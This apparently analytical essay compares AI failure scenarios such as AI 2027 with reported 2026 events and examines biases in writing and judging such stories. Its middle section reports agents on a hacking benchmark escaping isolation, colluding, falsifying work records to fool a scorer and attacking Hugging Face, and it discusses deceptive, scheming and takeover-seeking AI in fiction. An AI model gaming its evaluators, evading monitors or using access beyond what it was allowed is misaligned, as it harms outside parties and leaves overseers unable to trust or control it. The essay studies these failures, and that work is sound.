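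The update predicts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance at somewhat under half. He also reports that Christiano wants a pause and now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

The AI Futures Project, which did the grading, has a stake in the result because signs of acceleration support its case for slowing AI development. It published proposals for a slowdown in August and November, and someone from the project testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. But the same team reported slow progress in February, when its figures showed that.

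### Why the pace says little about discovery

If METR's November estimate is right, AI is already speeding up the research that improves AI, so the story correctly described this one mechanism. But it wasn't a discovery, because Good had argued in 1965 that this would happen.

The pace is much weaker evidence about the other mechanisms. *AI 2027* bases its figures for 2025 and 2026 heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, so accurate forecasts for those years mainly show that the trends continued. Its two endings also share every event until the committee votes in the autumn of 2027, so the accuracy of the earlier forecasts can't show which ending is more likely.

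A scenario could get every date right and still be wrong about the AI systems' goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the goal he and his co-authors chose for the story's AI. Revenue figures seem unlikely to change that estimate. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

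### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over the next five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

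*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a faulty test contributed to this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cotra also wrote the 2022 account of Alex, the model that learns to deceive its evaluators.

The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fake a proper solution or alter the record, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to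 evade.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small passages. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

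At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

### Searching the stories for the same events

The table lists four components of the July attack with the closest match among the stories already discussed.

| Component | Closest match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that should be isolated find a way to communicate | Christiano's 2021 story, where a factory colludes with its auditors | Partial |
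| Many agents join one action | *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Partial |
| Agents study the scorer and try to fool it | Christiano's 2021 story; Cotra's Alex | Match |
| A faulty test leads to real damage | None | Miss |

The stories match events most clearly in depicting AI systems that pay attention to whoever scores them. Alex works out how its evaluators think, and the AI systems in Christiano's 2021 story learn to make sure that nothing looks suspicious to the people checking on them. *AI 2027* includes a model that hides evidence that it failed a task to get better ratings, though only in rigged demonstrations. All these writers were using an old idea, which Campbell illustrated with police crime figures.

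The July agents misunderstood the scorer and worked for days to defeat a check that apparently didn't exist. AI systems in these stories, by contrast, usually understand the checks on them at least as well as their designers do. The closest parallel is HQU, the model in Gwern's story, which also acts on a mistaken belief, though its belief is about what it is rather than about a check.

The stories match events less closely on communication between agents. Christiano's factory and auditors have different jobs, and the factory gains by winning the auditors over. The copies of Agent-4 cooperate because their company puts them to work together. None of the stories has agents working on separate tasks who discover one another by accident.

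Part II of *What failure looks like* describes many AI systems turning on people at about the same time without planning it. Ngo doubted that they would all act at once. Hundreds of agents did act together in the July attack, but they planned it in messages, and many of them faced the same problem. Ngo's doubt was about systems with a great deal of influence to lose, so the attack doesn't settle whether he was right.

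The faulty test has no counterpart in the stories. People in them lack good tests or ignore the results, but no broken test gives AI systems a reason to attack an outside company. The hospital deaths in the January 2026 scenario come closest, because an AI system also does harm there while trying to perform well. But that system was doing the job its users had given it, while the July agents were trying to cheat.

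The mechanism has three steps: agents with impossible tasks face the same obstacle, an accidental channel lets them pool their work, and a single way of cheating would help them all. The agents therefore get further together than any of them could alone. Proper isolation would prevent this, and so might a rule that lets an agent report an impossible task without losing marks. None of the stories compared here combines these steps. A story that did so in June might have counted as a new combination, although researchers on collusion between AI systems may have described it earlier.

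The stories were more accurate about what AI systems would be able to do. *AI 2027* predicted that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. When the AI Futures Project graded this prediction in February, it was unsure how well AI could hack without human help, but by July there was much less doubt.

The stories did worse at predicting where an attack would come from. In the 2026 part of *AI 2027*, the company's security problem is mainly Chinese spies, and it is working to protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear where AI agents belong in that classification of attackers, but that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't yet secure against them.

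Much of what the stories describe also did not happen in July. Agent-4 hides its aims for months and wants lasting power, while the July agents seem mainly to have wanted to pass a test. This is only weak evidence against the takeover stories, because most of them involve more capable systems.

### Did trailing companies call for regulation?

Kokotajlo inferred from his private scenario that companies trailing a clear leader would start calling for safety rules, which is specific enough to compare with events. In September 2026, the calls came from the leading companies. Reuters reported that OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. The trailing companies were divided. Elon Musk, whose company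 makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right, while ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry didn't need to slow down.

This may not count against Kokotajlo, because his condition doesn't seem to have been met. *AI 2027* placed the other companies three to nine months behind the leader. In February the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, and a reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, since each was ahead in different areas. The gap was still small in November, when Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. These comparisons cover only released models, and a company could have a larger lead in private.

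The events of September therefore don't test the inference. The invented example of two firms and their safety checks fits them better. When two companies are evenly matched, neither can slow down alone without falling behind, so both can gain from a rule that binds them. The summer's incidents may also have frightened people at both companies, or made them expect regulation anyway.

A better test of the idea may be coming, because a clear leader could emerge if METR's November estimate is right and Anthropic's research is accelerating faster than its rivals'. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should include, and that OpenAI had proposed a measure of progress that could help companies pace themselves. Both companies already wanted some kind of limit, so another statement from OpenAI would be weak evidence. If Meta changed its mind after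 falling further behind, that would be stronger evidence.

### Matching in hindsight

Readers can easily find a prediction in a story once the event has happened. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2027* had predicted the takeover of coding agents in early 2026, "plus something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. The claim about coding agents is fair, since the story's section for early 2026 is called "Coding Automation". Whether the story also predicted the fight over Fable depends on how broadly one reads "something like".

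Some matches will also happen by luck. Suppose a story contains 20 details, and each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling something in the news. The chance of at least one match is about 64 per cent. Ten such stories would produce about ten lucky matches in total, and people would remember those rather than the details that matched nothing.

How well a story matches events also depends on how its mechanism is worded. "AI systems secretly cooperate" describes the July attack well, but "rival AI systems make a deal against their owners" doesn't. The match also depends on which components are compared, and the four in the table were taken from the attack after it happened. A list drawn up from the stories in June would probably have included secret loyalties and stolen models, and the July attack would have matched much less of it.

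Forecasters already have ways to limit this problem when they grade dates and quantities. The annual State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions and grades them in the next edition. It has graded 69 so far, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts that survey participants made before the results were known. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Aschenbrenner's essay, leaves several claims open because their deadlines haven't passed, and does not count two others as wins despite favourable headlines.

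A similar test for mechanisms could have four steps:

1. Before the period begins, researchers write each story's mechanism as a chain of causal steps and state what evidence would count for or against each step.
2. They add chains from other sources, such as ordinary lists of software hazards and some deliberately far-fetched plots.
3. At the end of the period, judges who don't know where each chain came from read every serious incident report and mark the steps they find.
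4. The researchers publish all the results, including the chains that matched nothing.

If the failure stories did no better than the hazard lists, their matches with events would probably be luck or common knowledge. Even if they did better, someone would still have to search for earlier descriptions of a mechanism before calling it new.

To test Kokotajlo's inference, researchers would first have to define a clear lead, perhaps as three months on an agreed index. They would then record each large company's position on binding rules before and after a company gained such a lead.

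The judges would also need better incident reports. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the transcripts, and had to let the company remove non-public information. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as America's transport accident investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal, which includes finding out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Without that information, a judge could see that the agents tried to fool the scorer but could not tell whether training had taught them to, which is the causal step Cotra's story is about.

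## What the genre leads writers to imagine and to leave out

None of the well-known failure stories begins with a badly made test, although the July attack on Hugging Face began partly that way. A benchmark with some impossible tasks makes a poor opening scene, so a writer looking for a plot will probably pass over it.

Bostrom called this problem good-story bias in a 2002 paper on the ways humanity could die out. People's sense of what could happen comes partly from films and novels, whose writers pick events that hold an audience. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be more likely than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so few films show it and it comes to seem far-fetched. Bostrom advised taking boring possibilities more seriously and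 dramatic ones less so.

Researchers who write failure stories want readers too, so the genre's bias toward drama can affect which events they think of. In *AI 2027*, a memo leaks and a committee decides what to do about Agent-4 by a close vote. A duller version could reach the same ending. The safety team files its memo while the manager who should read it is on leave, nobody calls a committee meeting, and Agent-5 is running by the time anyone opens the memo. Since the committee never meets, better arguments there would not help, but a rule that automatically stops work after a suspicious test would.

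Yudkowsky wrote about a related mistake in 2007, which he called generalizing from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people often replied with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A film is not evidence about AI, because its events are invented. People who know this can still go wrong by starting from the film and asking how far reality would differ from it, which leaves them little time for possibilities no film has shown. Failure stories can have the same effect on later writers. For example, the January 2026 scenario borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

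Readers' memories may narrow the range further. According to an article in Nautilus, people remember a story best when it contains a few strange ideas among familiar ones. In folk tales, for example, people turn into animals more often than into plants, and the tales that follow this kind of rule most closely are more famous. A machine that schemes like an ambitious courtier has about the right amount of strangeness, though nobody seems to have tested this on stories about AI.

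### Alien animals with eyes and legs

In the early 1990s the psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to imagine, draw and describe an animal from a planet very different from Earth. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, which uses a version of his task, quotes his 1994 finding that most of the creatures had "bilateral symmetry, sensory receptors, and appendages". Their left and right halves matched, and they had things like eyes and legs. The results were similar when Ward told students to use their wildest imagination, and when he and Cynthia Sifonis later asked for creatures wildly different from Earth animals.

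In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell (2019) used a similar task and collected only 25 complete responses, from students in Japan. Of the creatures, 88 per cent had eyes, 72 per cent had legs, and just over half had bodies like those of typical Earth animals. A fifth had really unpredictable shapes, such as a balloon or a chocolate bar, though the chocolate bar still had eyes, arms and legs.

Ward's explanation is that people take the first suitable example that comes to mind and change parts of it. He and his colleagues later tested this with two groups of students. Thirty students each listed the first 20 animals they could think of, producing 147 different animals in all. Another 71 invented an alien animal and then wrote down what had influenced them. Of these, 45 named at least one particular Earth animal. They mentioned 32 different animals, 29 of which were on the first group's lists.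 Animals that more students had listed also tended to influence more of the inventors.

Asking people to imagine one trait can lead them to add others. When Ward asked for creatures with feathers, students also gave them beaks. When he asked for intelligent creatures, they were much more likely to draw something human-shaped and wearing clothes. A writer who imagines an intelligent machine may likewise give it ambition, secrecy and a fear of death without deciding to. There are independent arguments for some of these traits, such as Omohundro's argument that a self-improving system would protect its goals. The writer should check that a trait comes from such an argument, because it would seem natural even without one.

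Examples can also pass on a theme without anyone noticing. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, had 44 students invent space creatures. About half first saw three examples, all with fangs, spikes and weapons, and were told not to copy any part of them. On average, their drawings contained 9 per cent of these three features, compared with 1 per cent for the students who saw no examples. Their drawings also contained 12 per cent of three other hostile features (horns, claws and protective coverings such as armour), compared with 3 per cent. The students who saw the examples had apparently absorbed the idea that space creatures are hostile and found their own ways to express it.

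Hardly any of the students realized this. Of the 142 who saw hostile examples across three experiments, only four mentioned hostility and could name even one feature the examples shared. In the second experiment, Marsh and colleagues got a similar effect by having students unscramble sentences with a hostile theme, without showing them any creatures. Someone who reads several takeover stories before writing one might therefore invent new kinds of treachery and believe that those stories had no influence.

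These experiments have limits as evidence about failure stories. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* points out that the tasks bring familiar examples to mind, and uses abstract shapes to reduce this effect. The students also had minutes rather than months to work, and they did no research. Resemblance to familiar examples isn't always a mistake, since an animal on a sunlit planet might well have eyes.

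### Eight stories compared

Critics often accuse failure stories of sharing a few habits. The villain is a machine with intentions, a handful of Americans and Chinese make the decisions, and everything happens very fast. The AI is brilliant, the institutions are passive, and the ending is final. The table compares eight stories to see how common these habits are, using the following rules:

1. Each story dates from 2019 or later and ends in a catastrophe or a lasting loss of control. The two parts of *What failure looks like* count separately, and *AI 2027* is represented by its race ending. Later stories set in the world of *AI 2027* are left out, because they would count the same setting several times.
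2. The main cause is an agent if the disaster would not happen without an AI system that seeks power or deceives people. Otherwise it is a process.
3. The place is the country or countries whose decisions drive the plot.
4. The duration runs from the first event the disaster depends on to the point where people can no longer prevent it.

| Story | Main cause | Main actors | Place | Duration | Ending |
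|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Process | Companies, officials, voters | Not specified | Undated, slow | People lose control |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Agent | Many AI systems | Not specified | Undated, slow then sudden | People lose control in a collapse |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Agent | Automated firms, AI auditors | Not specified | Undated, slow | AI systems take over and kill those who resist |
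| Production Web | Process | Competing firms, regulators | Worldwide | Years | Extinction |
| Gwern | Agent | One model, one company | Not specified | Days | AI takeover |
| Clymer | Agent | One model, one company, two governments | United States and China | About two years | A few survivors under AI care |
| *AI 2027* | Agent | Two companies, two governments, their AI systems | United States and China | About two and a half years | Nearly everyone dies |
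| Yudkowsky and Soares (Sable) | Agent | One model, one company | Not specified | One night to escape, longer to take over | Extinction |

Six of the eight stories in this sample blame an agent. None of the eight has human misuse as its main cause, although respondents in the 2021 survey gave war and misuse about a quarter of the probability. Kastner's story about the chief executive would have counted as misuse had it not been set in the world of *AI 2027*.

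A focus on America and China is less common than critics suggest. Only two stories have it, both from 2025, and they are also the two that cover politics most. A writer who wants to describe a treaty or a theft in detail has to choose countries, and America and China are the obvious choice. The stories also differ in pace. Events unfold slowly and without dates in all three of Christiano's stories, but quickly in the four that start from a particular company's model.

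The table can't show whether writers prefer definite endings, because the first rule excluded stories without one. It does show how complete the endings are. People die out or almost die out in half of the stories, and the struggle doesn't drag on in any of them. The table has no column for whether institutions are passive, because filling it in would require a judgement about every scene. Christiano's 2021 story is a clear exception to that passivity, since people in it work hard to keep the systems in check.

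The sample is small and hand-picked, Christiano wrote three of the eight stories, and no second person has coded them independently. More importantly, the fact that six of the eight involve scheming machines would show a bias only if such machines cause less than three-quarters of the real danger, and nobody knows whether they do. A better test would have two people who hadn't heard of these habits code every story in a large collection such as the AI Impacts vignettes.

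### The case against the form

One of the best-known criticisms of *AI 2027* comes from Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast conversation, she argues that the scenario makes the future look like something that happens to people. The story moves smoothly from one event to the next, so readers don't learn what drives the events or where they could step in. She thinks the research would have been more useful as a list of the main causes of AI progress and the ways to change them. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing.

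Huang also thought its actors were too neat. She said, admitting to a little exaggeration, that the United States, China, the president and the public each behave like one person. She found it odd that two votes on a committee decide between extinction and a wonderful future. She thought the story ignored that people have to decide to buy AI before it can spread through the economy. And she questioned why safety researchers who fear misaligned AI would let AI do so much of their research without enough checks.

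The last point is the weakest, because some researchers in the story do want to stop, and the story explains the pressure on them to continue. The point about the vote is stronger than it first appears. People could intervene at a vote, but few readers will ever sit on such a committee, and the scenario includes little about what anyone else could have done earlier. As a simple improvement, Reboot suggests marking each turning point and saying what a company or government could have done differently. For example, a note on China's theft of Agent-2 could explain how much better security would have had to be to prevent it.

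By Huang's account, Kokotajlo answered her online that the team would publish a positive vision and recommendations later, and that these would make more sense to people who first understood where the world was heading. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than leaving things to a few powerful people, because there were "no adults in the room". Huang replied that he probably underrated his own influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together. The recommendations came out as *AI 2040* in July 2026, 15 months after the forecast.

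In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike economic and destructive powers but hardly improves other people's ability to defend themselves. In his view, if AI can cure diseases that have been incurable for centuries, it should also help people detect an engineered virus, clean the air and protect their computers. He expects powerful AI to arrive later than 2027 and says that his arguments are stronger if it does.

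People in the story's race ending rely on Agent-5 itself for their defence, which partly answers Buterin's criticism. Better defences would help much more if they came from other AI systems that don't share Agent-5's goals. Buterin has therefore found a gap in the story, but filling it would take more than adding defences such as air filters.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a different view of the future in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They argue that people can remain in control of AI and that it will change society over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange the machines and reorganize the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes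 are dangerous have good reason to adopt AI especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about problems such as accidents, misuse and concentrated power, and they want societies to be able to absorb such shocks.

This view is hard to turn into a failure story. A hospital that spends six years testing a diagnostic system may save many lives, but the testing provides little plot. A writer who compresses time will probably remove the people who test, insure, complain and refuse to sign, who might prevent the disaster.

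The AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argued in part that adoption can be quick because doctors, lawyers and others start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Slow adoption also matters less in the story because the decisive research takes place inside OpenBrain, which doesn't need the rest of the economy to catch up. The November 2026 estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research supports the team on this point, although it provides little evidence about adoption in hospitals.

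The two sides agree on quite a lot. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they said that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon. A story can't settle that question, but its writer can at least include the people who slow things down and explain how the AI gets past them.

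*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that the scenario reminded him of a thriller. He also objected that it didn't give proper probabilities.

### The scenario contest

The *AI 2027* team held a contest for alternative scenarios, with prizes for the best. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most of the 15 or so entries were weak, and that he judged them mainly on plausibility, but also on coherence, readability and comprehensiveness. Some skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered. He cited Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future* as an example of the quality he wanted. It goes through the coming years in order and covers politics, ordinary life, technology and alignment.

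Kokotajlo marked down the entry with the sudden breakout, which is close to the film that Bostrom said nobody makes. He objected because he found it implausible, not dull, but a writer who wanted to do well would still have learned to add a more eventful middle. A contest for new threat models could ignore how well a story is written and how likely it is, and give the prize for a causal step that none of the judges had seen before.

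Kokotajlo especially wanted entries from people who expect AI to go well. He asked for at least a tenth of the detail in *AI 2027*, including how developers would align their systems and who would choose the systems' goals. An optimistic essay that Sam Altman published on the day of the interview disappointed him because it gave dates but didn't explain how anyone would make AI safe. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave no dates and assumed that alignment had been solved. Kokotajlo thought the most detailed positive vision available was his own team's slowdown ending, so people who worry a great deal about AI have written the leading accounts of both its failure and its success.

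### Choosing the conditions before the plot

Writers are unlikely to escape these habits just by trying to be original, since that barely helped Ward's students. A different starting point may help more. In 2004, Ward and two colleagues reported that students drew more original creatures when they started with what a living thing needs to survive than when they started with particular Earth animals.

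The Centre for Future Generations, or CFG, a European think tank, begins its scenarios in a similarly abstract way. It uses a method called morphological analysis, in which writers choose a combination of conditions before they think of a plot:

1. The team lists conditions that could shape the future of AI. It came up with 25.
2. It keeps those that matter most for decisions and don't largely follow from one another. This left nine, including whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement.
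3. It treats each condition as true or false and generates every combination. Nine conditions give 512.
4. It discards the combinations that seem inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
5. It groups the rest into about ten kinds of future and writes each one year by year.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents the results as five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. Some have more than one ending. The method makes writers consider worlds they might not have chosen. In one combination, researchers know how to align AI, but anyone can download a powerful model and misuse it.

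Old habits can return in the fourth step. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as such a high priority without that automation. This removed 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also left out worlds where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Choosing scenarios for their interest to policymakers is also a form of good-story bias. The team left public backlash out of the final nine conditions because it considered backlash a cause of other conditions, which makes the public easier to overlook.

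Outside reviewers can correct some of this. The team first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. But the 20 reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027*, so the two projects weren't independent. Someone using the method for discovery could also pick ten of the discarded combinations at random and write a page about each. Most would probably be useless, but they would show whether the team had thrown away something important.

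### Branches and opponents

Another remedy is to write several branches from the same beginning. *AI 2027* has two, but they split at its most dramatic scene, which may not be where a different choice would matter most. A writer can list every decision in the story, including dull ones such as who signs off a test, and reverse a few at random. Ten yes-or-no decisions would give 1,024 possible paths, which is too many to write, but three or four paths are enough to show whether the disaster depends on one choice or happens anyway.

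One person may steer all the branches to the same place, so it helps to bring in someone who expects a different future. The two writers could work like this:

1. They agree on a description of the present and each writes the next year alone.
2. They exchange drafts, and each marks the first event they don't believe and writes what would have to be true for it to happen.
3. They carry on to an ending, then each writes a version of the other's ending that the other accepts as fair.

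Narayanan and Kokotajlo would be a good pair to write a story together. In its second year, for instance, an AI company might announce that it had automated its research. Narayanan would have to explain what stops the company from using its new abilities outside its own offices, and Kokotajlo would have to explain who buys the product, who approves it and how long they take. Any step that neither could write convincingly would be a good place to look for a missing mechanism.

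### Stories with no antagonist

Six of the eight stories depend on a scheming machine, so a writer can try a story in which no person, government or AI system wants the disaster, seeks power or hides anything. They can all make mistakes and have reasons that would sound sensible if explained aloud.

Here is an invented plot for the middle of *AI 2027* that follows that rule. Agent-4 is honest, but Agent-3, which helped grade its training, slightly underestimates the danger of one kind of laboratory experiment. Agent-4 learns the same mistake. The researchers check Agent-4 with tools that Agent-3 built, so it passes. Agent-5 inherits the error in the same way. It does excellent work for two years, and laboratories around the world come to rely on it for safety approvals. Then it approves a series of experiments with a dangerous virus, every other system agrees, and the virus escapes.

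In the original story, researchers could look for signs of deception in the model's reasoning, but in this version they would find none because the model believes what it says. The remedy is to have people or independent systems check its judgements without using its predecessors' tools. The mechanism is therefore different but probably not new, since Sienicki and Sienicki had already noted that shared models can cause failures in many places at once.

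Writers who follow the ban may simply replace the evil machine with a greedy company. To check for this, they can replace each important character with someone decent and reasonably well informed, and see whether the disaster still happens. The ban also excludes some dangers that may be real, including most of those in Cotra's and Clymer's stories, so it makes sense as one exercise among several.

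Nobody has shown that any of these correctives produces more new mechanisms. A workshop could test the ban fairly easily by applying it to half of the participants and letting the rest write as they liked. Someone who didn't know which group wrote which story could then extract the mechanisms and search for earlier versions of them.

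## Probability, publication and side effects

Once a writer has a mechanism that seems new, someone has to judge how likely it is and whether to publish the story. The story makes likelihood harder to judge, because the details that make a plot convincing also make it less probable.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all (the conjunction rule), so each event a writer adds to a story lowers the chance of the whole story or leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten events, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Even at 95 per cent for each event, the chance is only about 60 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely will probably not notice how much less likely the whole story is.

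In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people broke this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85 per cent chose it because it sounded more like Linda.

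Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. Another experiment avoids that problem and is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982, 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul estimated the probability of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and failure stories are full of such reasons. With that reason, the less probable outcome seemed more than three times as probable as the break alone.

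The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second a higher figure. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25 per cent did. Someone judging a failure story could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the first event happens, then in how many of those the second also happens.

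Kahneman and Tversky also described the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. The AI Futures Project warns that the heuristic affects writers, who can picture the future they have spent months on more easily than the futures they haven't written.

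Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made them think it was less likely. Readers may therefore overestimate the probability of a robot army and underestimate that of gradual disempowerment, which has no single scene in which people lose control.

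Writing several scenarios, the usual advice to someone too attached to one, can lead people to overestimate how likely the scenarios are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, describes exercises in which experts gave probabilities for a complete set of possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec. Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. After the experts had worked through detailed scenarios, the total was well over 100. The effect was strongest among experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and had otherwise forecast better than colleagues with one big idea, because they could see how almost any of the stories might come true.

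Tversky and Derek Koehler measured a simpler version of this effect in 1994. One group of students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Another group gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 per cent.

Scaling the total back to 100 leaves the estimates distorted. Suppose an expert starts with 60 per cent for the status quo, 25 for reform and 15 for a break-up. She writes stories about reform and break-up, which raises them to 45 and 35, and the total reaches 140. Dividing everything by 1.4 gives 43, 32 and 25. The status quo has lost 17 points, although she has learned nothing new about the country. It is safer to write down the probabilities before the stories, and to write a story about the status quo too.

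### Judging the mechanism separately

A mechanism can be likely even if a story containing it is not, because many other stories contain it too. The HarbourMind story needs a particular insurer, storm and collision. Its mechanism needs only that ports depend on one system that hides its errors, that they dismiss their human backup, and that something unusual exposes the errors. If each of these three steps had an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, all three would happen about half the time, compared with 11 per cent for a story of ten such events. (Real ports would probably deserve lower figures.)

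The mechanism can also start in several ways, but the story can show only one. If an insurer, a regulator and the ports' own managers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of rewarding low error reports, the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make a danger look too small. In 2021 Carlsmith split his argument about power-seeking AI into six claims, gave them probabilities between 40 and 95 per cent, and arrived at about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. People struggle to imagine that the first five steps have really happened, so they give the sixth a probability that fits today's world. They also rarely assign 99 per cent to any step, and they forget other routes to the same outcome. A sceptic can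 make almost any story look negligible by dividing it into enough steps, so a story should be divided only where events could really go another way.

### Underwriters for stories

Carpenter and colleagues propose taking the probabilities away from the people who write the stories. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, would supply them in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
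2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the two sets of figures into one estimate.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

The United States government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. It asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The imagined bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. No such attack has happened. The exercise is mainly about losses, so it offers little guidance on the harder question of how likely the attack is.

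The combined estimate is the sum of each catastrophe's frequency multiplied by its average cost. For example, suppose real disasters happen once in ten years and cost $20 billion each, or $2 billion a year on average. If the underwriters give an imagined disaster a 1 per cent chance each year and a cost of $500 billion, it adds $5 billion, for a total of $7 billion a year. An analyst who uses only the historical record gets $2 billion. If there is a 20 per cent chance that this analyst would have thought of the imagined disaster anyway, the expected figure is $3 billion, which is still $4 billion too low.

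The estimate leaves out disasters nobody has imagined. By design, it also excludes losses that build up slowly, so gradual disempowerment wouldn't count until it caused sudden damage.

In the model, disasters strike at random, and one doesn't make the next more likely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often come in bursts after someone discovers a new method, and that a damaged power grid can disrupt transport and finance. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, making the estimate less certain but not biased. This is the weakest assumption, because Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters erred in one direction.

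Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggerated fears separately, and worry that one inflated estimate could push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay AI. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. The procedure guards against this only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers and grow more sceptical as the disasters get bigger.

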